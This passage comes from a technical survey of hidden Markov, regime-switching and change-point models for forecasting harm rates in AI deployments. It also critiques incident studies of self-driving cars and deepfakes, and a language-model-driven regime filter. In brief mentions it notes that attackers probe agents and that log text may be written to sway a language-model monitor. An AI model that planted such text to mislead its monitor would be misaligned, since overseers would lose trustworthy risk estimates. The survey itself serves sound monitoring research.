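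The gap between the forecast and the long-run share shrinks by 12% a day, whatever the operator believed at the start. Its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.88, or about 5.4 days. After the two alarms, the gap is 91.1% − 16.7% = 74.4 points. The forecast probability of the elevated state is therefore 82% one day ahead, 47% seven days ahead and 18% thirty days ahead. At the harm rates assumed earlier, the expected rate is 2.9 harmful sessions per 10,000 on day 7 and 1.7 on day 30, which is also the long-run average.

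A better monitor wouldn't improve the thirty-day forecast much, because even knowing today's state with certainty would change it by only about two points. An operator can reasonably use the model to decide on this week's permissions, but for next quarter's budget the long-run share is just as good and much simpler.

The useful horizon depends on how long regimes last. The factor 0.88 is one minus the onset rate minus the recovery rate, so the higher rate mostly determines it. If elevated spells lasted 100 days on average instead of 10, the factor would be 0.97 and the half-life about 23 days. But a deployment with such long spells would also have fewer shifts from which an analyst could estimate the rates.

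### Recovery is easier to forecast than onset

After the two alarms, the elevated state is more likely for each of the next six days, and the ordinary state is more likely from day 7. So the model forecasts a change, which a persistence forecast never does. But the model can't forecast a change from ordinary to elevated. If a deployment is certainly ordinary today, the probability of the elevated state rises towards 16.7% and never exceeds it, so ordinary is the more likely state at every horizon, as in the persistence forecast.

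This is partly because an elevated deployment has a 52% chance of recovering at some point within a week, while an ordinary one has a 13% chance of becoming elevated. The recovery forecast is based on how long elevated spells usually last, not on evidence that a particular spell is ending.

The bigger limitation is that the two-state model includes no warning signs before an onset. The alarm probability on an ordinary day is 5% whether the next onset is tomorrow or two months away, so an analyst can use alarms to detect a shift only after it has happened, usually one to several days later. Real deployments may well give earlier signs, for example when attackers probe an agent for weeks before they find a way in. To use such signs, an analyst would have to add a "probed" state with a higher onset rate or let the transition probabilities depend on outside events. Either change adds rates to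 estimate, and data for the existing rates are already scarce.

### Fitting the model when nobody sees the states

So far the rates were given. In practice an analyst has to estimate them from the signals alone. With visible states this was a matter of counting moves and dividing by row totals. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM), which HMM users call the *Baum–Welch algorithm*, does the same with fractional counts. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, describe it as probably the most widely used method. It alternates between two steps:

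1. Take the current guesses for all the rates and use smoothing to compute the probability of each state on each day, and of each move between neighbouring days.
2. Treat those probabilities as counts and re-estimate the rates. The new onset rate, for example, is the expected number of moves from ordinary to elevated divided by the expected number of ordinary days from which a move could start.

For the earlier sequence of an alarm, a quiet day and another alarm, smoothing with the original rates gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.84 and 0.85 for the elevated state. That adds up to 2.54 elevated days, of which 1.70 had an alarm. The new estimate of the alarm probability in the elevated state is therefore 1.70/2.54, or 0.67, up from 0.40. Three days are far too few, but the arithmetic for a year is the same. The analyst repeats both steps until the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed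 signals under the fitted rates, stops increasing.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure ends at a local maximum that depends on where it started, and there may be a higher one elsewhere. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starting points and keep the best result. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) used 150 random starting points for every model they fitted. They used a different maximisation method, which has the same weakness.

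### Can alarms reveal the rates at all?

It isn't obvious that they can. In the example, an alarm goes off on 10.8% of all days. A 40% chance of an alarm on one sixth of the days and 5% on the rest would produce that figure, but so would 20% on half the days and 1.7% on the other half. We can't tell which is right without knowing the order of the days.

The order of the alarms provides the missing information. On the day after an alarm, the chance of another is 24.7%, and the excess over 10.8% is then multiplied by 0.88 each day. This rate of decay determines the sum of the onset and recovery rates. The frequency of three alarms in a row helps to separate the remaining quantities.

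Gassiat and colleagues proved a general version, in which the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines every parameter if the number of states is known, the transition matrix has full rank, and the states' signal distributions are linearly independent. With two states, these conditions require only that tomorrow's state depends on today's and that the two alarm rates differ. But a yes-or-no alarm allows at most two linearly independent distributions, so the theorem doesn't cover a third state. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) covers more states by treating groups of several observations as one. Its results hold for all but a negligible set of parameter values.

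Both results assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the signals, which would take unlimited data. With finite data, being close to an exceptional case is nearly as bad as being in one. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, worked out how bad for two states. Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on the onset and recovery rates, $\varepsilon$ a lower limit on the size of the daily factor (0.88 in the example), and $\zeta$ a lower limit on the distance between the two signal distributions. In the worst case, the number of observations at which the parameters become learnable grows in proportion to

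$$\frac{1}{\delta^2\,\varepsilon^4\,\zeta^6}$$

If shifts become half as frequent, the data requirement can rise fourfold. If the gap between the alarm rates halves, say from 5% and 40% to 5% and 22.5%, it can rise 64-fold. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so an operator can't use it to calculate how many days of data to collect. But it does suggest that improving the monitor could help more than collecting data for longer. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet also argue that when EM performs poorly on nearly identical signals, the main cause is a lack of information in the data, which a better algorithm wouldn't fix.

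### Choosing the number of states

The theorems take the number of states as known, but nobody knows how many conditions a deployment has. The likelihood can't settle it, since adding a state never makes the best fit worse. Analysts therefore use criteria that charge for each parameter. With $\mathcal L$ for the likelihood, $k$ for the number of parameters and $T$ for the number of observations, the two most common are

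$$\text{AIC} = -2\log \mathcal L + 2k \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log \mathcal L + k\log T$$

and the lowest score wins. With a yes-or-no alarm, two states need four parameters and three states need nine. For a year of daily data, AIC accepts the third state if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 5, while BIC demands almost 15.

Pohle and colleagues tested these criteria and a third, ICL, which also rewards states whose signals are clearly distinct. They used simulated data with exactly two states. In seven scenarios, the data had some feature that the fitted models ignored. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which each criterion correctly chose two states. The original study was about animal movement, and the deployment examples were added here as illustrations.

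| Feature the model ignored | Possible example in a deployment | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| A few outliers | A logging fault that causes a burst of flags | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Signal distribution of a different shape | Occasional very heavy days | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Daily rhythm | Office hours | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | Customers with different workloads | 3% | 79% | 96% |
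| Spells with a typical length | Faults that engineers fix in about three days | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory of earlier states | A fix that rarely fails on its first day | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Signals that stay correlated within a state | One user who triggers flags for days | 0% | 5% | 100% |

AIC chose too many states in most runs, even when the model was correctly specified. BIC always chose the right number when the model was correct, but it was usually wrong when the model left something out, because an extra state could account for the missing structure. An operator who follows BIC might therefore mistake a weekend pattern in the signals for a third risk level.

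ICL looks best in these simulations, which suited its preference for distinct states, but it can miss real states that overlap. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023) simulated data with three regimes. With 250 observations, ICL chose two regimes in every run, while BIC found all three in 49% of runs. With 500 observations, BIC found all three in 96% of runs. Two states overlap heavily if a monitor can distinguish them only by whether the chance of an alarm is 5% or 40%, so ICL is a risky choice here.

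The data sets in the animal-movement study had 5,000 observations, equivalent to nearly 14 years of daily logs. An operator with one year of logs could well have the opposite problem and fail to detect a regime that exists. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule can reliably choose the number of states, and recommend combining the criteria with model checks, expert knowledge and the purpose of the analysis. Extra states do little harm if the aim is to predict the next signals, but they matter a great deal if someone is going to label one of them "dangerous".

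### A fitted state need not mean danger

EM returns numbered states, and swapping the numbers doesn't change the fit. The analyst decides to label the state with more alarms "elevated". But more alarms could also come from a stricter monitor, or from a customer whose harmless work resembles an attack. Such a state is real in that it lasts and has its own alarm rate, but the harm per session may be no higher than usual.

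Sometimes no amount of data from the same signals can separate a dangerous condition from a harmless one. Suppose each day of a busy spell is either harmless or dangerous, at random and independently of the day before. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) uses a construction of this kind to show that two such states can be indistinguishable from a single state with mixed signals. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge a similar limit in their model, which divides risk among data, hardware and the AI model. They say behaviour alone may not determine the division, and they use ratings of each component as a starting point.

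An operator can estimate the harm rate in each state by having reviewers examine random sessions from days that probably belong to it. The operator can also use the reviewers' verdicts to fit the model, although a few dozen labelled days have little influence among hundreds of unlabelled ones. *Incorporating sparse labels into hidden Markov models using weighted likelihoods improves accuracy* (2024) gives the few labelled observations extra weight to address the same problem in studies of animals that researchers rarely observe directly. Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI deployment, where it would also give extra weight to reviewers' mistakes.

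### The cost of rare shifts

Even an analyst who could see the states would struggle to estimate the onset rate. Suppose half a year of records contains 150 ordinary days, 30 elevated days and three onsets. The estimated onset rate is 3/150 = 0.02 a day, the figure used throughout the example, with a 95% interval from about 0.004 to 0.058. The chance of at least one onset in the next seven days was 13% in the earlier calculation, but across this interval it ranges from about 3% to 34%.

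The error also affects the estimate of the present. With the recovery rate and alarm probabilities unchanged, an onset rate of 0.004 makes the long-run share of elevated days 4%, and one alarm raises the probability that the current day is elevated to 24%. With an onset rate of 0.058, the long-run share is 37% and the same alarm raises the probability to 82%. The recovery rate is also estimated from only three events, so the average elevated spell could last anywhere from under four days to almost seven weeks, and the half-life of the forecast is uncertain too.

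More data narrow the interval slowly, because its width depends on the number of onsets, not the number of days. Estimating the onset rate to within about 25% either way would take roughly 60 onsets. At one onset every 60 days, that is ten years, and no operator will run the same model with the same tools for that long. In an HMM, the analyst also has to infer the onsets from alarms, so the true uncertainty is even larger.

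Large logs can make the problem worse if the analyst fits the model to random extracts to save computing time. According to *Targeted stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo for hidden Markov models* (2018), this kind of sampling may miss a rare state altogether. An operator who keeps only a sample of the logs runs the same risk.

When the rate could be as low as 0.004 or as high as 0.058, an operator can average the forecast over all plausible rates, which gives a single probability that accounts for the uncertainty, or plan for the worst plausible case. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) takes the second approach, with HMMs whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. Its monitor is designed to overestimate the risk by using the most pessimistic values in those ranges. In the example, the worst-case forecast of onset within seven days would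 be 34%. This approach is sensible if a missed onset would be disastrous, but an operator with little data would get high forecasts mostly because the data are scarce.

### Pooling and priors

The obvious way to get data on more onsets is to include other deployments. If ten similar deployments each had three onsets in 150 ordinary days, pooling their data would give an interval of about 0.013 to 0.029 for the daily rate. The seven-day probability would then lie between 9% and 18%, which is precise enough for planning.

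That calculation assumes that all ten deployments share one onset rate. If they don't, the pooled rate may be wrong for all of them, as it was for the agent runs that mixed debugging with client emails. The calculation also assumes that their shifts are independent. If all ten use the same underlying model and three faulty updates caused all thirty onsets, there are still only three events to learn from, and the interval should be nearly as wide as before. This problem is most likely among deployments built on the same provider's model, which are also the easiest to pool.

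A *prior* is a compromise between pooling all the data and ignoring past deployments. It treats earlier experience as a limited number of imagined observations. Suppose past deployments averaged one onset per 100 ordinary days, and the analyst counts this experience as 200 imagined days with two onsets. Adding the new deployment's three onsets in 150 days gives 5/350, or 0.014 onsets a day. The range for the seven-day probability narrows from 3–34% to about 3–19%. For a new deployment with no onsets in its first 60 days, the estimate would be 2/260, or 0.008 a day, instead of an implausible zero.

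For more than two states, the standard choice is a *Dirichlet prior*, which adds imagined moves to each row of the transition matrix. Laplace smoothing is the special case that adds the same number for every move. *Belief at Risk* mentions such priors as a possible extension, but its filter uses a fixed transition matrix that Dixon chose in advance. A fixed matrix makes the assumptions easy to inspect, but the filter's probabilities don't account for uncertainty about the transition rates.

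The 200 imagined days were also a judgement. If the analyst had counted past experience as 1,000 days, the estimate would have been 13/1,150, or 0.011, and the three observed onsets would have had little effect on it. With so few shifts, an operator should recompute the forecast under several priors. If the decision changes with the prior, the deployment's own record contains too little data to determine it.

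## Regime-switching models of incident rates

Regime-switching models of incident counts use two things that a yes-or-no alarm discards: the number of incidents and the amount of use.

Regime switching became a standard tool in economics after James Hamilton's 1989 paper on US recessions. He modelled the quarterly growth of US output, $y_t$, as varying around an average that depends on a hidden state $s_t$, with a lower average in recessions than in expansions. The state follows a Markov chain. With one lag instead of Hamilton's four, the model is

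$$y_t - \mu_{s_t} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu_{s_{t-1}}) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average in each state and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The term with $\phi$ allows one good quarter to follow another without a change of regime. A basic HMM has no such term, which is one reason why it can end up with too many states. Nobody labels the recessions in advance, and the analyst estimates them from the growth figures by filtering.

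### Counts and exposure

Incidents come in small whole numbers, so the usual model for them is a Poisson distribution whose rate depends on the regime. If $E_t$ is the exposure on day $t$ and $\lambda_{s_t}$ is the rate per session in the current regime, then

$$Y_t \sim \text{Poisson}(E_t\,\lambda_{s_t}), \qquad \log \text{E}[Y_t] = \log E_t + \log \lambda_{s_t}$$

The term $\log E_t$ is called an *offset*. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling use within a regime doubles the expected number of incidents.

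Take the harm rates assumed earlier, 1 in 10,000 sessions in the ordinary regime and 5 in 10,000 in the elevated one, and suppose that reviewers find every case. On a day with $y$ incidents, the evidence multiplies the odds of the elevated regime by

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{y} e^{-E(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)}$$

On a day with 20,000 sessions, the expected number of incidents is 2 in the ordinary regime and 10 in the elevated regime, so observing six multiplies the odds of the elevated regime by about 5. On a day with 40,000 sessions, the expected numbers are 4 and 20, and observing six divides those odds by about 570. A model without the offset for session count would change the odds by the same factor on both days.

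A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, which is too small if incidents come in clusters. The *negative binomial* distribution adds a dispersion parameter $\alpha$, which raises the variance to $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean. With a mean of 2, a Poisson model gives a 1.7% chance of six or more incidents in a day, while a negative binomial with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 6.3%. An analyst who uses the Poisson model on clustered incidents will therefore detect regime changes that never happened. Counting rules also affect the clustering. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or one that spreads across many deployments, should count as one incident or many.

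Road-safety researchers have used these models since at least 2008. Malyshkina, Mannering and Tarko (2008), in *Markov switching negative binomial models*, fitted two hidden states to five years of accident counts from interstate highways in Indiana. Two states fitted the data better than one, and the more common state was safer and tended to coincide with better weather. That link is reassuring because it ties an estimated state to something observable. An operator should look for a similar link, for instance with a software version or a group of customers.

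The weekly version in *Markov switching models* (2008) assumes that all road segments are in the same state in a given week, and therefore uses many counts to estimate each week's state. A provider could make the same assumption about customers who use the same model. This would make its estimate of each week's state more precise, but it would not add onsets from which to estimate the transition rates.

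Some records consist mostly of periods without incidents. *Zero-state Markov switching count-data models* (2008) gives the Indiana roads one state with almost no accidents and one with ordinary counts, and lets each segment move between them. This model fitted better than *zero-inflated* models, which also have a near-zero state but don't let a segment switch. Many zeros alone don't justify such a state, though. In the self-driving-car record of Abraham and colleagues, 57% of months have no incidents, but a constant Poisson rate of 75 incidents in 128 months would leave 56% of them empty.

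### When a known event changes the odds

The two-state HMM gives an ordinary deployment the same 2% chance of onset every day, but operators know about some risky days in advance, such as the release of a new model version. A common extension makes the onset probability depend on the event:

$$P(\text{onset on day } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,x_t)}}$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 on the day of an update and 0 otherwise. With $a = -3.89$ and $b = 2.51$, the probability of an onset is 2% on a normal day and 20% on an update day. If an update is due within the next week, the chance of at least one onset that week is $1 - 0.98^6 \times 0.80$, or 29%, compared with 13% in a week without an update.

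The transition matrix now varies by day, so the analyst forecasts the state on day 7 by multiplying the seven daily matrices in order instead of raising one matrix to the seventh power. The chance of being in the elevated state on day 7 is 26% if the update happens that day, but 18% if it happens tomorrow, because the deployment then has time to recover.

Estimating $b$ is the hard part. If shifts followed two of the last ten updates, the estimated probability of a shift after an update is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 56%. The chance of an onset during the week then lies between 14% and 61%. If no shift has ever followed an update, the best-fitting $b$ is minus infinity, which implies that updates carry no risk, so estimating $b$ also requires a prior.

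A stricter monitor changes the number of flags but not the risk, so its start date belongs in the equation for flag counts rather than the one for transitions between regimes. If an operator installs a new model and a new monitor on the same day, the operator can't use the flag counts to separate their effects. Installing them a few weeks apart would help.

### Regimes that return and breaks that last

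A regime-switching model normally assumes that the same few regimes recur. This helps with forecasting because past elevated spells show how long the current one might last. But some changes are permanent. If attackers get a free tool that anyone can copy, the incident rate may never return to its old level, and an average that includes the earlier years will be misleading.

*Change-point methods* divide a record into segments and don't assume that any segment resembles an earlier one. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), a widely used algorithm, finds the division that minimises

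$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment}} (y_t - \bar y_{\text{segment}})^2 \;+\; \rho K$$

where $\bar y_{\text{segment}}$ is the segment's average, $K$ is the number of change points and $\rho$ is a penalty for each one. A low penalty produces many short segments and a high one produces few. The result is a list of dates, with no probability attached to them and no forecast of the next change.

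An HMM can also represent a permanent break if its transition matrix sets the probability of return to zero. But when the data contain one shift and no return, they fit both a permanent break and a long regime that will eventually end.

### Correcting the public record

Abraham and colleagues applied a hidden Markov model to self-driving car incidents and PELT, a changepoint method, to both car and deepfake incidents. Their 75 vehicle incidents come from 565 media reports dated July 2014 to February 2025. They planned to correct the counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention before looking for regimes.

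The delay correction, or *nowcasting*, divides each recent count by the share of incidents that the press should have reported by now. The fitted delay distribution implies that about 59% of reports appear within 30 days, so one known incident from a month ago counts as 1.7. But a month with no reported incidents stays at zero. The correction also covers only the last six months, although the fitted distribution implies that about 18% of reports take longer than that to appear.

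Exposure was measured in miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which cover only 48 of the 128 months, so most of the phase labels are based on raw incident counts. Those 48 months had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about half over the period, but the trend is too noisy to distinguish from no change (p = 0.274). The rate is also rough because the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California.

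They did not correct for media attention in the vehicle case, reasoning that spikes in coverage after a fatal crash are brief. For deepfakes, they included Google searches for the word in a regression. But people may search more because there is more harm, in which case adjusting for searches unavoidably removes part of the risk the analyst wants to measure.

### Six states from 128 months

The vehicle HMM had six states, to match the six phases, and assumed that the signal in each state follows a normal distribution. Such a model has 47 free parameters (30 transition probabilities, six means, six variances and five starting probabilities) for 128 observations, 73 of which are zero. A two-state Poisson model would need five parameters.

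The fit failed because the monthly counts take only five values, from 0 to 4, and the fitted normal distributions collapsed onto them. A normal distribution with almost no spread gives a huge likelihood to values exactly at its centre, so the likelihood rises when each state covers a single count, such as months with one incident. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They published no fitted states, and the only transition matrix in the paper is the hypothetical one. They suggest a Poisson or categorical HMM for future work.

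Elsewhere, though, the paper cites the HMM, PELT and a clustering method as agreeing on the same regimes. The HMM can't support that claim, and the other two barely agreed (an adjusted Rand index of 0.025, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A simpler description fits the counts about as well. Their variance is only 1.2 times their mean, and allowing for clustering improved the fit by next to nothing. (The methods section gives a ratio of 12 to 14, which seems to be left over from an earlier analysis of media reports.)

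Separate rules assign the phase labels, using the month's count relative to the average and its slope over three months. With so few incidents, these rules are sensitive to small changes in the count. Months with 0, 0 and 1 incidents have a slope of 0.5, ten times the threshold for "rapid expansion". The labels also depend on the cutoff for a high count, because a month with a single incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.3, but its published totals, 13 months of "endemic and unmitigated" and 26 of "endemic and mitigated", match its sensitivity analysis for a cutoff of 0.5. At 0.3, all 26 mitigated months would become unmitigated.

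### The comparison with mandatory collision reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check the news-based record against a much fuller one, from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months, but those dates span 74.) They did not check everything that the method produces:

| Output | Compared with collision reports? | Result |
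|---|---|---|
| Monthly incident counts | Yes | Correlation of 0.123 |
| Phase labels from the rules | Yes | 15.3% agreement, 9.7% expected by chance |
| PELT change points | Yes | Two of the DMV series' five also found in the news record |
| Hidden states of the HMM | No | Degenerate fit |
| Transition probabilities | No | None published |
| Twelve-month forecast | No | |

The study is therefore strong evidence against using these rules to identify risk phases from news reports, but it provides almost no evidence for or against HMMs.

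Shifting one series by up to six months either way raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant. The small number of incidents partly explains the weak correlation. If the press covered a fixed share of collisions, averaging 0.8 a month, and the true rate varied with a standard deviation of half its mean, random variation in such small counts would still limit the correlation to about 0.41. So even unbiased news coverage would have produced a low correlation in this test, though probably not as low as 0.123.

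The phase agreement works out at a *kappa* of 0.062. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} \approx 0.062$$

Much of the disagreement between the news and DMV labels comes from months with no incidents in the news record. There were 46 of these among the 85 months, and they were labelled "no evidenced occurrence" under the rules. No month in the DMV series received that label, so these months could not match. In the other 39 months, the labels agreed 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance.

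The two shared change points, February 2021 and November 2024, are weak evidence that the two series shift together. Every change point in either series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the algorithm probably considered only every fifth month. If three change points in one series and five in the other were placed at random among the 14 candidate months, they would coincide about once on average, and at least twice 27% of the time.

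Cruise, a robotaxi company, is the clearest example of what the news record misses. It suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and PELT found the break in Cruise's own DMV series. In the news record, the average level rose over the following six months because the suspension attracted coverage. A model that used the suspension to predict transitions would have wrongly associated taking cars off the road with higher risk.

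That increase was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes around the other 16 events Abraham and colleagues tested, which included fatal crashes, new regulations and launches. Of the eight events they expected to reduce risk, four were followed by higher counts and three by lower ones. So we can't estimate the coefficients for event-dependent transitions from this record.

### A forecast that is hard to fail

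Abraham and colleagues forecast 0.8 vehicle incidents for each month of the year starting in March 2025, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. They used an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. The fitted model is equivalent to a running average that gives the latest month a weight of under 5%, so the four incidents in February 2025 moved the forecast by only about 0.15.

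The number of incidents can't be negative, so the interval covers zero, one or two incidents a month. A Poisson process with a constant rate of 0.8 a month would stay in that range in 95% of months. The yearly total would be a better test, since it should fall between about 4 and 16 if the rate is 0.8.

The accompanying phase forecast, "endemic and mitigated" for all twelve months, is bound to be wrong much of the time. At 0.8 incidents a month, about 45% of months would have no incidents, and the rules label every such month "no evidenced occurrence". The forecast applied the rules to the average of 0.8, but actual monthly counts are whole numbers.

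Nobody seems to have compared the forecast with the database's later entries. According to Mengesha and colleagues, crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator under its rules for automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. This increase doesn't refute a flat forecast of news-reported incidents, because the news record has so little connection with mandatory reports.

### The deepfake break of March 2022

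The second case covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 involving deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, Abraham and colleagues used a stand-in for exposure. They added up the stars eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They then fitted a negative binomial regression of the number of incidents on this index, Google searches and a curved time trend, and ran PELT on the difference between actual and predicted incidents.

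PELT detected a lasting rise in March 2022, and the average stayed 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with self-driving cars, where a few identifiable companies can suspend their fleets after a crash, whereas nobody can recall a tool that thousands of people have copied. The argument is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than their word "irreversible" suggests.

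After 43 months without a return, the monthly chance of one could still be as high as 6.7% (at 95% confidence), which would mean a 57% chance within a year.

The result also depends on the penalty. With values from 3 to 7.5, PELT divides the record into three segments, and risk stays high in the last one. With values from 1 to 2.5, which include the 2.43 used for vehicles, it finds five. In the fifth, from February to September 2025, adjusted risk is back near its historical average, even though incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month. The GitHub index had grown almost as fast as the incidents. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really fell or the index outgrew it.

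The date is uncertain too. The deepfake change points again all fall at multiples of five months from the start, so the March 2022 break could have happened any time from late 2021 to mid-2022. In the paper's sensitivity check, the break falls in February 2022 if the stars have a half-life of 6 or 12 months, but in September 2021 with the 24-month half-life that the main analysis uses. The paper connects the break with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its own list of tools attributes an explosion in 2023 to Roop. The adjusted measure takes the logarithm of the count, so the low level before the break depends on the value the analyst substitutes for zero in the many months without incidents.

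Deepfake incidents clearly rose, from about 0.2 a month before a break in mid-2020 to 6.5 a month after it, but their future rate is uncertain. Three forecasting methods gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year, depending on whether they treated the recent surge as a peak, a plateau or the start of further growth. A regime-switching model would require the same choice, because the record contains only one regime shift.

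Labelling a period also takes judgement. The period since March 2022 counts as "endemic and mitigated" under the six-phase rules, but Abraham and colleagues call it "endemic and unmitigated" because they found no policy that had permanently lowered the risk.

### Expert judgement in place of the model

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models should inform the choice of phase, but that people who know the technology must make that choice. To illustrate, they read the vehicle reports themselves and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This works because they know which companies were operating and can ignore incidents in which a human driver was supervising the car.

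It is a demonstration, though, rather than a test, because no independent panel labelled the months without seeing the DMV data. There is therefore no expert agreement score to compare with the 15.3%. The reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in miles. That assumption rules out the kind of shift a risk forecast is supposed to find. Abraham and colleagues accept that their three turning points are changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

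### What remains without exposure data

The classification framework of Mengesha and colleagues compares two periods and estimates only whether harm grew faster than exposure. A bias that stays the same in both periods, such as the press always reporting one crash in ten, cancels out.

The evidence falls into four ranked tiers: direct measurement, estimates pieced together from partial sources, expert estimates and abstention. Analysts should abstain when experts can't agree or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They attach an uncertainty factor to each number. A factor of 1.5 means the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. A simulation turns these factors into a weight for each possible classification.

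For automated vehicles, crashes grew 1.9-fold from 2024 to 2025 while estimated miles grew about 3.3-fold, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The framework therefore gives a weight of 91% to "mitigating", its label for growing exposure with falling harm per mile. The mileage estimates are partly guesswork, based on industry totals and Waymo's announcements. The 91% assumes an uncertainty factor of 1.5 for the miles, and with a factor of 2 the same formulas give about 62%.

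They abstained on deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but these include scams without deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Abraham and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the classification framework, drew a conclusion about deepfakes using GitHub stars as the measure of exposure. Abstaining is safer for a forecast of the risk level, because stars measure interest in a tool, not how often people use it to deceive others.

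An analyst without exposure data can still report a minimum amount of harm and, if reporting habits haven't changed, whether total harm is growing. Sometimes a rough bound on exposure is enough to tell whether the risk level rose or fell. If harm grew 1.5-fold and use at least doubled by every plausible estimate, the risk level fell. This comparison gives only the direction of a past change between two periods. It doesn't provide transition probabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that it also misses any rise and fall within a period.

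## Models with richer evidence: language-model judgements, operator actions and continuous states

The models described so far reduce each day's records to an alarm or a count. This leaves out much of what an operator knows, such as what users wrote, how the operator responded and whether things have been gradually worsening. Researchers have extended the hidden Markov model to use each of these, but nobody seems to have shown that any of the extensions can forecast harm from a deployed AI system.

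### A language model's judgement as the signal

An ordinary HMM requires the probability of each signal in each state. An analyst can estimate this for an alarm, but not for a particular customer email. *Belief at Risk* therefore uses a language model to read the day's evidence and definitions of the regimes, then return a probability for each regime. The language model also writes a rationale that reviewers can check, but the calculation doesn't use it.

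The filter predicts today's belief $\tilde b_t(s)$ from yesterday's with the transition matrix, as before. It then combines this prediction with the language model's probability $q_t(s)$:

$$b_t(s) \propto \tilde b_t(s)\,q_t(s)^{\eta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the filter then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The exponent $\eta$, between 0 and 1, *tempers* the language model's judgement to guard against overconfidence. At 0 the filter ignores the judgement, and at 1 it uses the stated odds in full. At 0.5 it uses their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 count as only 3 to 1.

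However, the formula uses the language model's *posterior*, the chance of the state given the evidence, where Bayes' rule requires a *likelihood*, the chance of the evidence given the state. The posterior already includes an assumption about how common each state is, so multiplying it by the filter's own prediction can count that assumption twice.

Suppose the filter and the language model both start from a 16.7% chance that the deployment is elevated. The language model reads the logs and raises its estimate to 40%. Since both had the same starting point, the filter's estimate should also rise to 40%. But the formula multiplies the filter's odds by 2/3, the odds equivalent of 40%, which lowers its estimate to 11.8% even though the logs were evidence for the elevated state. Tempering with $\eta = 0.5$ gives 14.0%, which is still below the starting point.

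The usual correction is to divide by the probability $r(s)$ that the language model would have given each state before it saw the evidence:

$$b_t(s) \propto \left(\frac{q_t(s)}{r(s)}\right)^{\eta}\,\tilde b_t(s)$$

With $\eta = 1$ this gives 40%, as it should. Speech engineers made the same correction in the 1990s when they combined neural networks with HMMs. Dixon's formula omits the correction, so it works as intended only if the language model starts out treating every regime as equally likely. An operator could instruct the model to do so, or estimate $r$ by averaging the model's answers over many days, but either method needs checking.

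Evidence in the logs can also be counted more than once. If the language model reads the last 30 days of logs every morning, one incident influences 30 updates. A low $\eta$ reduces the effect of this repetition, but it weakens new evidence by the same amount. Logs also contain text written by users and by the agent, some of which may be meant to influence the language model's judgement.

### The trial on share prices

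Dixon tested the filter on daily share prices from 2021 to 2025, not on an AI deployment. The prices were for five large US companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The four regimes were risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. Neutral was the most likely regime on 84% of days, and the crisis probability rose during the tariff dispute of spring 2025 and the conflict between Israel and Iran that June.

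Those dates are plausible, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. The regime labels used to check the beliefs come from a rule based on market behaviour before and after each day, and Dixon doesn't treat them as ground truth. The paper defines a Brier score, a measure of how accurate probabilities are, but doesn't report its value. It also omits the transition matrix, the value of $\eta$ and any comparison with the language model's unfiltered answers, so we can't tell whether the filter helped. The training data of a language model used in 2026 may also have included accounts of these events, in which case its judgements partly reflect hindsight.

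The test may also be shorter than it looks. The published shares of days in each regime can't come from the roughly 1,255 trading days in those five years, but they exactly match a total of 269 days.

### A risk score that vanishes in a certain crisis

The paper takes its name from a score that multiplies three quantities:

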